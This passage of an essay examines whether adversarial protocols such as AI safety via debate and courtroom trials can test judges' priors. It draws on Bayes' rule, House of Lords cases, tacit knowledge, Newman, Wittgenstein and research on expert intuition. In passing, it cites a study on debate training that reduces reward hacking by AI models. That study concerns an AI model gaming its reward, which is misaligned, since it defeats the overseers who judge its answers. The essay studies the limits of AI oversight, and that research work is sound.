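# Unarguable priors and background knowledge as a limit on adversarial verification

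## Verdicts that turn on priors, and the argument that debate cannot test them

In an adversarial protocol, parties with opposed interests argue over a question and a judge decides between them. In a trial, for example, each side calls witnesses, cross-examines the other side's, and tells the court what its opponent would rather leave out. The judge, meaning anyone who gives the verdict, including a juror, did not see the events and may know nothing about the technical matters in dispute. The judge relies on each side's interest in exposing the other's mistakes.

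*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the idea to AI. It proposes that two AI systems argue before a human who could not answer the question alone, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The human may have known none of this at the start, but the dispute has narrowed to a point about passports that they can settle.

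Many disputes do not narrow like that. Someone deciding whether a business partner would forge a signature, or whether a rescue plan for a failing company would work, relies partly on what they have seen of other partners and companies. Two careful people with different experience can hear the same arguments, agree about every piece of evidence, and still reach opposite conclusions. Further argument might not help them, however much they hear, and a little probability theory makes the difficulty precise.

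### Two judges who agree on all the evidence

A prior is how probable someone takes a claim to be before weighing the evidence presented in the case at hand. It comes from background knowledge, meaning the person's general beliefs and experience. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of an expert who testifies that the bloodstains on a defendant's jacket are ten times more likely if the wearer hit the victim than if he did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, but this alone does not establish how likely it is that the defendant hit the victim.

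Bayes' rule, in what statisticians call its odds form, joins the two quantities:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds on the claim after the judge has taken the evidence into account. If exactly one of the two possibilities is true, odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

Suppose two judges hear the same case and accept the same likelihood ratio of 20. The first thinks claims of this kind are rare and starts at odds of 1 to 1,000. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 0.02, or a probability of about 2%. The second starts at odds of 1 to 10 and ends at 2 to 1, or about 67%. In a civil court, where the claimant wins if the claim is more likely than not, the first judge must find against the claimant and the second for the claimant. Neither can make an intermediate finding. Lord Hoffmann, in *In re B (Children)* (2008), decided by the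 House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, described fact-finding as a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. The court must hold either that the event happened or that it did not.

With a likelihood ratio of 20, the verdict changes at prior odds of 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%. Judges with different priors will still agree if both priors are on the same side of that threshold. They will also agree if the evidence is strong enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a 1983 Minnesota paternity case, in which an expert put the chance that a random unrelated man would match the child's genetic profile at 1 in 1,121. If the real father is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 1,121, which is enough to bring even the sceptical judge to the same verdict.

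| | Prior odds | Probability after a likelihood ratio of 20 | Probability after a likelihood ratio of 1,121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 1 to 1,000 | 2% | 53% |
| Second judge | 1 to 10 | 67% | 99% |

So the trouble lies with evidence of middling strength, which is what people usually have when they bother to argue.

Courts reason in this way without using numbers. The House of Lords' *In re CD* (2008), handed down on the same day as *In re B*, concerned a life prisoner in Northern Ireland who was released and then recalled after his niece accused him of sexual abuse. A panel of commissioners had to decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether he had abused her and her younger sister. The panel thought it beyond doubt that someone had abused both girls, and reasoned that it was therefore not inherently unlikely that the culprit was a family member. The Court of Appeal quashed the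 decision because it thought such abuse by a relative was still abnormal and the panel should have demanded more cogent evidence. The Lords sided with the panel. Much of the disagreement among the three tribunals was about how improbable the accusation was to begin with, and had little to do with what any witness had said.

The Lords quoted Lord Hoffmann's earlier example that a court needs better evidence to be satisfied that an animal seen walking in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. Nobody needs to call a witness to say how common dogs are in London parks. Lord Carswell, who gave the main opinion, called such considerations "matters of ordinary experience" and left them to the good sense of those deciding the case.

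Something similar happens with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge rules on whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Its instructions allow solutions to use well-known undergraduate facts without proof, but tell it to fail any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. The judge decides which facts count as "standard" and which as "advanced". In another study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the AI judge's instructions explicitly include a prior belief.

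### What makes a step checkable

A checkable step is a part of an argument that the judge can test, with a known chance of exposing an error if there is one. The requirement that this chance be known matters most. It comes from *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, in which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) asked how a person with limited time can decide whether to accept a language model's claim when they could not have produced the supporting argument themselves.

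The running example is a conference schedule that a model proposes and claims has no conflicts. Before any discussion, the organizer lists all J requirements. Each session must fall within the hours when its speakers and room are available, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room may overlap. The organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose the requirement is that Lee's two sessions do not overlap, but according to the records Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The check fails regardless of what the model says.

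If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the J requirements is false, and a random draw picks a false one with probability at least 1/J. A faulty schedule therefore passes one check with probability at most 1 − 1/J, and n independent checks with probability at most (1 − 1/J)^n. These guarantees are weak when the list is long. With 100 requirements, a faulty schedule can survive a single check 99% of the time, and an organizer who never makes a mistake needs 299 checks to bring that down to 5%. Zhang and colleagues likewise arrive at more than 300 checks for an organizer who carries out each one correctly nine times in ten. Going through the whole list once would be better, since it takes only 100 checks. Still, the organizer knows in advance how strong the guarantee is, and it holds however cleverly the model answers.

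Bayes' rule also applies to passed checks. If a sound schedule always passes, and a faulty one passes the whole series at most 5% of the time, then a clean run has a likelihood ratio of at least 20, the figure the two judges accepted above. At exactly 20, a judge who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the schedule was sound would put the probability at only about 2% after every check had passed. Zhang and colleagues note that the score that builds up during their protocol is not the probability that the claim is true.

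Some debate protocols direct debaters towards checks of this kind. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), the instructions tell each AI debater to begin by finding two to four concrete checks that would settle the matter, such as a logical contradiction, a factual mismatch or a breach of the stated requirements. These may fall short of the strict definition, since they need not come with a known detection rate, but they serve the same purpose.

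Suppose a colleague who has run conferences for twenty years looks over the schedule, finds no clash, and says, "This kind of plan usually fails." She may well be right. Her remark acts as a prior because, before anyone has looked at the details, it assigns a low probability to the event going well. But the organizer has no list to draw from. It is unclear which plans count as "this kind," how many she has seen, and whether she remembers the ones that went smoothly as well as the disasters. She might mention a conference that ran two hours late, and the organizer might ask what it had in common with this one. That conversation might be sensible, but nobody could say how likely the questioning was to expose her generalization as false if it were false. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, a question that only asks for clarification can guide later checks but adds nothing to the evidence,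 and contested judgments fall outside their guarantees.

### The limit argument

Together, the cases of the two judges and the experienced colleague lead to a four-premise argument about what adversarial protocols can do at all.

1. Some correct verdicts depend on a prior as well as on the evidence presented.
2. Nobody can set out some of these priors as checkable steps.
3. An adversarial protocol tests only what the parties can set out and attack.
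4. The judge has no other way to test the prior.

Therefore, for these verdicts, no adversarial protocol tests what decides them.

The opening premise is about "correct" verdicts, which makes it stronger than the observation that people bring priors to their verdicts. It means that a judge who left priors out would get things wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the example of a blood match that 5% of unrelated people would show by coincidence. If the defendant had only a 1% chance of being the source of the blood before the match, the chance after it is about 17%, not the 95% that the coincidence rate alone might suggest.

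"Unarguable priors" are priors that nobody can set out as checkable steps. The person holding the prior must be unable to do this, not just reluctant. If the colleague could produce a file of two hundred past conferences, with their schedules and outcomes, her prior would be arguable, even though she had not argued for it yet. The premise concerns cases where no such file exists and she cannot reconstruct one from memory. Irving and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their own proposal. They wrote that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalize, and that it is hard to hold a debate about such questions.

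These procedures can test only what the parties set out, because they rely on an opponent to attack it. In AI debate, one system wins by pointing to a flaw in something the other has said, and in court, counsel cross-examines a witness on testimony the witness has given. A belief that the judge already held, and that neither party has asserted, gives an opponent nothing to attack. Irving and colleagues describe an awkward case in which one debater opens with a falsehood that the human judge already believes. Both debaters know it is false, but the rebuttal may rest on premises that they accept and the human does not.

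Without the final premise, the argument would conclude only that debate leaves the prior untested and that the judge should test it some other way, perhaps against records of how similar cases came out. The final premise rules out any such test. The formal model in Zhang and colleagues shows how natural it is to leave the prior untested. In that model, the verifier's domain knowledge is an input, alongside whatever tools they have, and it stays fixed for the whole review because the checks apply only to the claim.

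A verdict that debate cannot test may still be true, since the judge who started at 1 to 10 may have had exactly the right prior. Advocates can also still change that judge's verdict by arguing about the evidence. If cross-examination cuts the likelihood ratio from 20 to 5, the judge's probability drops from 67% to 33%. The first judge would need a ratio above 1,000 to change verdict, and advocates cannot reach that by arguing, however skillfully, about evidence with a ratio of 20.

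### Revealing, testing and correcting

Besides testing a prior, a protocol might reveal it or correct it. Revealing a prior means letting others know what it is. The commissioners in *In re CD* did this when they wrote that they saw nothing inherently unlikely in a relative being the abuser, and the Court of Appeal seized on the sentence. Testing a prior means putting it through a procedure with a known chance of showing it to be wrong, if it is wrong. For example, a witness had told the commissioners that the abuser is a male relative in most cases of child abuse, and a large enough set of well-documented cases could support or refute that claim. Correcting a prior means moving the judge from a less accurate prior to a more accurate one.

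In practice, disclosing a prior, testing it and correcting it can happen separately. The two judges could announce their priors of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10 and learn exactly why they disagree, without learning which of them is right. A judge might also see a prior fail a fair test and keep it anyway. Irving and colleagues worry about something similar called belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than its logic. A prior can also become more accurate without being tested. A moving closing speech might shift the first judge's prior from 1 to 1,000 up to 1 to 10, which would correct it if 1 to 10 were accurate. But the speech might have shifted the judge just as far if 1 to 1,000 had been accurate.

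## Four ways in which knowledge can resist argument

The second premise of the limit argument is that some priors cannot be set out as checkable steps. Suppose the conference organizer presses the experienced colleague on her remark that this kind of plan usually fails, and she cannot defend it. She may know the reason but not have mentioned it. She may be using a skill that she cannot describe. Her reasons may be too many and too slight to list. Or she may hold a belief that she can state but cannot support with anything more certain. These cases look much the same to the organizer, but an opponent has much more to examine in some than in others.

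### Knowledge that nobody has asked for

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. They needed contact with someone who already knew how. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that much of this knowledge was tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or an expert does not realize what a newcomer needs to hear. He calls this relational tacit knowledge, though "unsaid" describes it better than "tacit" because its holders could state it.

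Ordinary conversation depends on a great deal of unstated knowledge. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin imagines a driver who explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion would rather go to the supermarket last, because of the ice cream. The driver objects that traffic that way is horrible at this hour, and the companion replies that it is Saturday. Neither mentions that fish spoils, ice cream melts or Saturday traffic is lighter, but either could do so at once.

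The conference colleague may be in the same position. Perhaps two of the rooms are in buildings ten minutes apart, and she assumed that the organizer knew. Once she mentions the distance, the organizer can check it on a map. We can therefore test for unsaid knowledge by asking a specific question and seeing whether another person can check the answer independently.

A failed question is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the organizer may have asked about the wrong thing. Collins adds that unsaid knowledge looks and feels just like the deeper kinds until someone puts it into words. An expert who sincerely says she "just knows" may therefore be wrong about whether she could explain. An insincere expert has an obvious motive to say the same, because opposing counsel cannot challenge the reasoning behind a judgment that supposedly can't be put into words.

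### Skills that their holders cannot describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the phrase "tacit knowledge" famous, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted by Knowledge Jump, a reference site on learning). A person can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. The colleague may see trouble in a draft programme in the same way, without being able to say which line is wrong.

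Polanyi's example establishes that the person with the knowledge cannot state it, but the second premise requires that *nobody* can. Stephen Henry contrasts Polanyi's aims with Collins's in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review of Collins's work that draws its examples from medicine. Polanyi was interested in the process of knowing, whereas Collins wants to separate knowledge that people could in principle make explicit from knowledge that they could not. Collins's distinction is the relevant one here.

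Besides relational knowledge, Collins distinguishes two other kinds of tacit knowledge. One is somatic, meaning that it belongs to the body. Chicago Reference, on its page for Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. The rider cannot explain how she does it, but Collins thinks science could, so the knowledge is not out of everyone's reach.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but every other practitioner would know that this was not a proper move. Collins says that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He adds that this is not a prophecy, since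 someone may yet find a scientific explanation of social life.

All three kinds usually occur together in a single activity, so it makes little sense to call a whole profession's knowledge tacit when some of it, such as a baker's recipes, can be written down.

One way to look for tacit knowledge is to have an expert write down everything she can and give the instructions to a capable newcomer. If the newcomer's judgments soon match hers, she was able to state what she knew. If they match only after a year of working beside her, the instructions left something out. Even this result is provisional, because a better interviewer might have drawn out better instructions. Experiments can measure how much of a skill carries over when an expert puts it into words.

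### Cases with too many small reasons to list

The theologian John Henry Newman wanted to show that people can be rationally certain of things they cannot formally prove. His *Grammar of Assent* (1870) defends religious belief, but much of its argument concerns everyday facts. In the part that the Newman Reader publishes as *Informal Inference*, he argues that certainty about concrete matters comes from accumulating independent probabilities. These are too slight to settle anything individually, and too numerous and subtle to turn into a chain of deductions.

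One of Newman's examples is the belief that Great Britain is an island. His readers had learned it as children, seen it on every map and never heard anyone deny it, and the country's history and trade took it for granted. Yet few of them had sailed round the island or met anyone who had. Newman thinks their certainty is entirely reasonable, but says they cannot give a satisfactory analysis of the proof. He is just as sure that he will die one day, and wonders how he would "fare under a cross-examination" about it. A questioner could ask him how many deaths he has seen, and what power the past has over the future or other people's fate has over his own.

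By Bayes' rule, grounds that look thin one at a time can be strong together. Suppose someone has thirty independent considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Their combined likelihood ratio is about 192,000, which takes the sceptical judge, who began at odds of 1 to 1,000, to odds of about 192 to 1, or a probability of 99.5%. If an opponent completely discredits one consideration, the probability falls to 99.2%. The opponent would have to discredit thirteen of the thirty to make the claim less likely than not.

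The multiplication is valid only if the considerations are independent. If all thirty derive from one old map, together they count as roughly one consideration, and the sceptical judge ends at about 0.15%. Newman saw this danger, and asked what proof there was that people did not all believe that Britain is an island "on the credit of each other". An opponent who can find a common source weakens the case far more than one who rebuts the considerations one at a time, and doesn't need a complete list of them.

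Newman compares reasoning from many small probabilities to a polygon inside a circle. As the polygon gains sides, it gets closer to the circle without ever coinciding with it. Similarly, the probabilities converge on a conclusion that they never strictly prove, and someone has to judge when they have come close enough. In the chapter *The Illative Sense* (Newman Reader), he gives that name to the fully developed power of judging and concluding. It is specific to particular subjects, so a person may have it in history but lack it in philosophy. He also concedes that it supplies no common measure between minds.

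This makes it hard to bring into a dispute, as Newman shows with the historians of early Greece and Rome, learned men who worked on the same ancient accounts. Henry Fynes Clinton presumed that the people named in early tradition were real unless there was a reason to reject them, while George Grote and George Cornewall Lewis put the burden of proof on whoever defended the tradition. Newman blames their disagreements on "tacit understandings" that each writer brought to the evidence.

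But rivals had made these understandings explicit. Grote had pointed out in print that the word "tradition" led people to assume an accurate original report that later tellers had corrupted, and Lewis had called that assumption the keystone of the whole argument. Its holders had not defended this prior, and exposing it did not establish how often ancient traditions begin with an accurate report.

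Unlike a person with a tacit skill, a person with a cumulative case keeps producing reasons when questioned. Other people can examine many of these reasons, and losing one barely affects her confidence. The same is true of a stubborn person, but further questioning can tell them apart, because the person with a cumulative case should become less confident once a good share of her reasons have failed.

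Newman admits that explicit argument about the small points is sometimes possible, but finds it "too unwieldy" for constant use. His objection applies to arguing about all of them, and a judge could examine a sample instead. If a fifth of her considerations are false, the chance that fourteen random picks miss every false one is 0.8^14, or about 4%. Sampling suits a cumulative case better than it suits the conference schedule. A small sample will probably miss a single false consideration among a hundred, but this does little harm, whereas missing a single clash among a hundred requirements leaves a schedule that doesn't work.

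A random draw needs a list to draw from. If the colleague chooses which considerations to mention, she will offer the ones that come easily to mind, and these may be her best. An opponent can improve the sample by choosing the topic, for instance by asking about the last three conferences in the same building, but this is still not a random draw, and its chance of exposing an error is unknown. Sampling also doesn't test how she weighs the considerations. In a murder trial that Newman describes, each witness gave the jury a piece of the story, which the defence could challenge. The judge asked the jurors for the degree of certainty on which they would decide the most important matters in their own lives, but no witness could tell them whether the pieces together justified that much certainty.

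### Beliefs with nothing more certain beneath them

A belief that is easy to state can also resist argument. The philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to know for certain that he had a hand and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1969) examined these claims in *On Certainty*, a posthumous book drawn from notes of his last eighteen months. He opens by remarking that anyone can derive such a proposition from others, but that the others may be no more certain than it is. P. M. S. Hacker, who edited and translated the 2025 edition, stresses that the original editors selected these remarks from notebooks on several subjects, so it would be a mistake to expect a finished theory.

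Wittgenstein compared some propositions to hinges, which must stay fixed so that questions about other things can turn on them. A court that wants to know whether a signature is genuine does not ask whether ink rearranges itself overnight, although nobody on the court has investigated the matter. Wittgenstein called the general picture of the world an inherited background, and Crispin Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, takes him to mean that such propositions are not the results of empirical inquiry at all. They are held firm by the beliefs around them. To doubt the ink, someone would also have to doubt chemistry, archives and most of their own memories of reading.

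The organizer can find out whether the colleague has reached a hinge by asking for her grounds and then asking whether she is any surer of them than of the belief. Suppose the colleague says that past conferences are some guide to future ones. If the organizer asks why, the colleague can only answer that the past has been a good guide before, which assumes what she is trying to show.

A hinge can still be false. One of Wittgenstein's examples was that no one had ever been on the moon. He wrote that the whole system of physics forbade believing otherwise, since nobody could say how a traveller would overcome gravity or live without an atmosphere. Engineers had answered both questions by the time the book appeared in 1969, the year of the first moon landing. His account allows for such changes, since he compared fixed beliefs to a river bed, which guides the water but can shift over time.

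The moon landing changed a belief by supplying evidence. Wittgenstein also imagined a different kind of change, in which Moore meets a king raised to believe that the world began with him. Moore might change the king's mind, but Wittgenstein calls this a special kind of conversion, in which the king comes to look at the world differently, perhaps because the new picture is simpler or more symmetrical. The king's new belief would be more accurate, even though he had never tested it.

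### What the Tortoise shows

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland* and a logician, gave the classic demonstration that reasons must run out somewhere. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, takes two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- **A.** Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- **B.** Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
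- **Z.** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. The dialogue then goes as follows.

1. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it.
2. Achilles says that he must now accept Z. The Tortoise asks why, and Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. This is a new hypothetical, D, and the Tortoise grants it too.
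3. The Tortoise still declines to accept Z. Achilles warns that logic would take him by the throat, and the Tortoise has him write down what logic would tell him as E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

Achilles adds each statement to justify the step to Z. But once he writes it down, it becomes another premise, and the Tortoise can ask what justifies the step from the longer list. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

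Carroll's dialogue drew no published reply in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to it, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Its lesson is that people must use some rules of inference without first arguing for them. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is learning to *do* something. The same applies to probability. A judge might accept the prior odds and the likelihood ratio but refuse to multiply them, and adding Bayes' rule to the list of agreed facts would not help.

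Priors can still be challenged. The Tortoise disputes only the step from A and B to Z, and Carroll explicitly allows for another reader who accepts the step and rejects the premises. A prior such as "one business partner in ten would forge a signature" is a premise, so anyone may reject it and ask for evidence without falling into the regress.

The regress also affects all reasoning equally. The organizer who looks up the times of Lee's two sessions must still infer that they overlap, and Carroll's Tortoise could refuse to make that inference. If Carroll's argument made priors uncheckable, it would also make this easily checked step uncheckable.

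### Deep disagreement and its critics

Fogelin used Wittgenstein's hinges to explain why some disputes never end. In his account, people in a normal argument share many beliefs and agree on how to settle their differences. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up. A deep disagreement comes from a clash between framework propositions, the principles that each side reasons from. The parties may be careful, unbiased and in agreement on all the facts, yet still disagree.

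Fogelin's main example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents say that quotas are unfair because they benefit some people who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another, so it owes that group a remedy. Both sides may accept the same history and statistics, but they disagree about whether groups, or only individuals, can have moral claims, and Fogelin does not see how anyone could settle that. He recommends bringing hidden principles into the open in normal arguments, but he thinks that doing so in a deep disagreement uncovers a whole system of beliefs and ways of acting that support one another. He concludes that argument is impossible in such cases and that only persuasion is left.

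Judges who start from 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10 are not usually in that position. They disagree about how often claims of a certain kind are true, which is like the question about triples, except that nobody may have compiled the records. Their disagreement would become deep if one of them rejected the idea of consulting records, like the people Wittgenstein imagined who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Peter Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, but argues that such a disagreement may concern a single proposition. A judge therefore need not have an alien world view to be unmoved by argument.

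Andrew Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, replied to Fogelin that people do not need to find common ground before they can argue, because argument often produces it. Each side can bring out hidden strengths in its own position and hidden weaknesses in the other's, and either may give way. Lugg thought the quotas debate had already moved noticeably towards a position both sides could accept.

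This is a good reply to the claim that argument is pointless, but it is less useful for a trial or a timed debate. Lugg grants that reason may be unable to settle a question now and may contribute only later, but a court has to decide by the end of the case. If people come to agree over many years, that does not show that the arguments persuaded them, since people also tire of a quarrel or follow fashion.

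Richard Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, also rejects Fogelin's thesis. He replies that two people who both suspend judgment no longer disagree, and may have been perfectly rational. Leah Henderson (2020) objects that this answers only one reading of Fogelin and leaves aside his concern with common ground. A court also cannot suspend judgment in this way, because Lord Hoffmann's binary system allows no finding of "undecided".

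Two other responses bear on the limit argument. Larry Wright and a co-author separate Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from his radical claim that no rational method can. The limit argument needs only the modest claim, because it concerns adversarial protocols and would still hold if the parties could settle the matter rationally by collecting data instead of arguing. David Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could know that their disagreement is deep. They would surely have to try arguing first, since they can't otherwise tell a deep disagreement from one that nobody has argued well.

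### Which cases support the second premise

Unsaid knowledge doesn't support the premise, because an opponent with a motive to ask awkward questions is about as good a way to draw it out as any. Hinge beliefs fit the premise's wording, since nobody can argue for them from anything firmer. But the judge and both parties nearly always share them, so they rarely explain why one judge finds for the claimant and another against. They are a danger mainly when everyone shares a false one, because neither side has a reason to attack it. Fogelin's deep disagreements also fit, though his examples concern moral standing rather than probability.

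Tacit knowledge is the main support for the premise. Collective tacit knowledge fits the word "nobody" best, at least for now, while somatic tacit knowledge fits only until someone works out the science. A cumulative case supports the premise partly. A critic can sample its separate considerations and dispute their independence, but cannot test the weighing in these ways. Newman describes that weighing as a personal gift, confined to one subject and passed on imperfectly in words, which makes it sound very much like a tacit skill itself. The premise therefore depends on how much of what experts know would stay unstated under good questioning. If Collins is right that every kind of tacit knowledge feels the same from inside, the experts' own impressions cannot settle how much that is.

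## Expert intuition: when it is reliable and how much of it can be put into words

The second premise of the limit argument requires expert intuitions that are accurate and that nobody can put into words. Each requirement needs its own evidence, because an expert may be right without being able to explain why, or explain herself fluently and be wrong. If the conference colleague's hunches about doomed plans are no better than guesses, the organizer loses nothing when the colleague cannot defend them. If the hunches are good but an interviewer could turn them into a list of warning signs, they are not unarguable.

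### When intuition is accurate

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies choose what to do when they have no time to weigh many options. The researchers expected the commanders to narrow the choice to two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one.

Kahneman and Klein's 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes how a fire commander makes a recognition-primed decision. The fire resembles others he has fought or imagined, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out, and if he expects it to work, he does it. If it has a flaw, he alters it, and if he can't easily do that, he considers the next action that occurs to him. He could probably talk a colleague through this deliberate check, but he might find it much harder to say what made the fire resemble the earlier ones.

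Klein admired expert intuition, whereas Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. Intuition can therefore be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

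Firefighting and neonatal nursing do fairly well on both counts, since buildings tend to give some sign before they collapse and infants some sign before an infection becomes obvious. Share prices do badly, because if public information predicted a rise, the price would already have risen. Long-range political forecasting also does badly. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. People can still develop reliable intuition in an uncertain environment. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets pay off often enough for people to learn to recognize them. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus dating from the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

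People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

The conference colleague's record has a milder version of this problem. If organizers drop the plans she condemns, she never learns whether they would have worked. Her skill may also vary by task. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, and give the example of auditors who are good with accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. In twenty years of conferences, she might have learned a great deal about sessions overrunning, because she finds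 out the same day, but very little about why people stay away.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

A judge who cannot follow an expert's reasons may be tempted to rely on how confident the expert sounds. Kahneman learned to distrust such confidence while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well he would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate.

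Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that confidence often depends much more on how consistent a person's information is than on how good it is. Weak, redundant evidence is very consistent. Newman's cumulative case has this weakness, since someone whose considerations all come from one source may feel as certain as someone whose considerations are independent. The person relying on one source will also speak with more assurance than she should, and her listeners are likely to believe her.

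Some experts know their limits. Klein found that weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because they learn of their mistakes quickly. But a judge who has just met an expert cannot tell from her manner whether she knows hers. Kahneman and Klein recommend asking about the environment she works in and her opportunities to learn it. An opponent can ask about both in open court, even if the expert cannot say how she reached her opinion.

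### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

Later work has weakened the result but not reversed it. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians, most of them from psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were clearly better in 63, clinicians were better in 8, and the remaining 65, about half, showed no difference. The formula therefore did at least as well as the clinician in 94% of the comparisons.

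Most of these tasks offered only weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong as well, so the results don't mean that clinicians are bad at their jobs. Kahneman and Klein point out that these studies gave no evidence of clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula had found. People usually find strong cues by themselves, given enough practice and feedback. Formulas do better with weak cues because statistical analysis can detect them and the formula then applies them the same way every time.

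A formula of this kind is a prior that anyone can argue about. An opponent can object to a variable or test the whole formula on past cases. But building one requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and some confidence that conditions will not change too soon. A lender predicting which borrowers will default can meet these requirements, but a court deciding whether a particular partner would forge a signature may not be able to.

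### A model of the judge that beats the judge

A statistician can try to make an expert's judgment explicit by modelling the expert's answers, even without outcomes to learn from. Lewis Goldberg did this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The 861 patients had already been classified as one or the other from other evidence. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best predicted *the clinician's own answers*. He then tested the clinicians and their models on new cases, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

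This looks impossible, since Goldberg built each model entirely from one clinician's answers. A little algebra explains it. Suppose that judgments are numerical scores on a standard scale, and split each one into the part that the model predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Let *R* be the correlation between judge and model. Then

judge's accuracy = *R* × (model's accuracy) + √(1 − *R*²) × (remainder's accuracy)

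where accuracy means correlation with the truth. If *R* is 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.5 and the remainder is pure noise, the judge scores only 0.4. The judge would beat the model if the remainder had an accuracy above about 0.17.

Any insight the clinicians could not put into words would be in the remainder, including any subtle reading of a whole profile that a weighted sum of its scores cannot reproduce. Goldberg's result suggests that the remainder was mostly inconsistency, such as the same person reading the same profile differently on different days. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis found strong support for the same effect across many other tasks.

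Goldberg's task was unusually easy to model, however, because everything relevant was already a number on a page and the patient was not in the room. A nurse at a bedside notices much that nobody has scored, so a model built only from the chart could leave out the best part of her judgment. Such a model also may not describe how the clinician thinks, but a set of weights that reproduces her verdicts and that anyone can test would be enough for an opponent in a dispute.

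### One minute of instruction

Chick sexing is an often-cited example of knowledge that experts can't put into words. Egg producers want to separate males from females within a day of hatching, and professional sexers do this by glancing at a structure the size of a pinhead. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that the sexers claim in many cases to have no idea how they decide. One sexer, quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, recalled a colleague saying of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

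Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of the skill of sexing chicks would fit on a sheet of paper. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part of each photograph that mattered for telling the sex. They noticed that the circled structure bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. None of the sexers they interviewed could remember seeing such a diagram in training.

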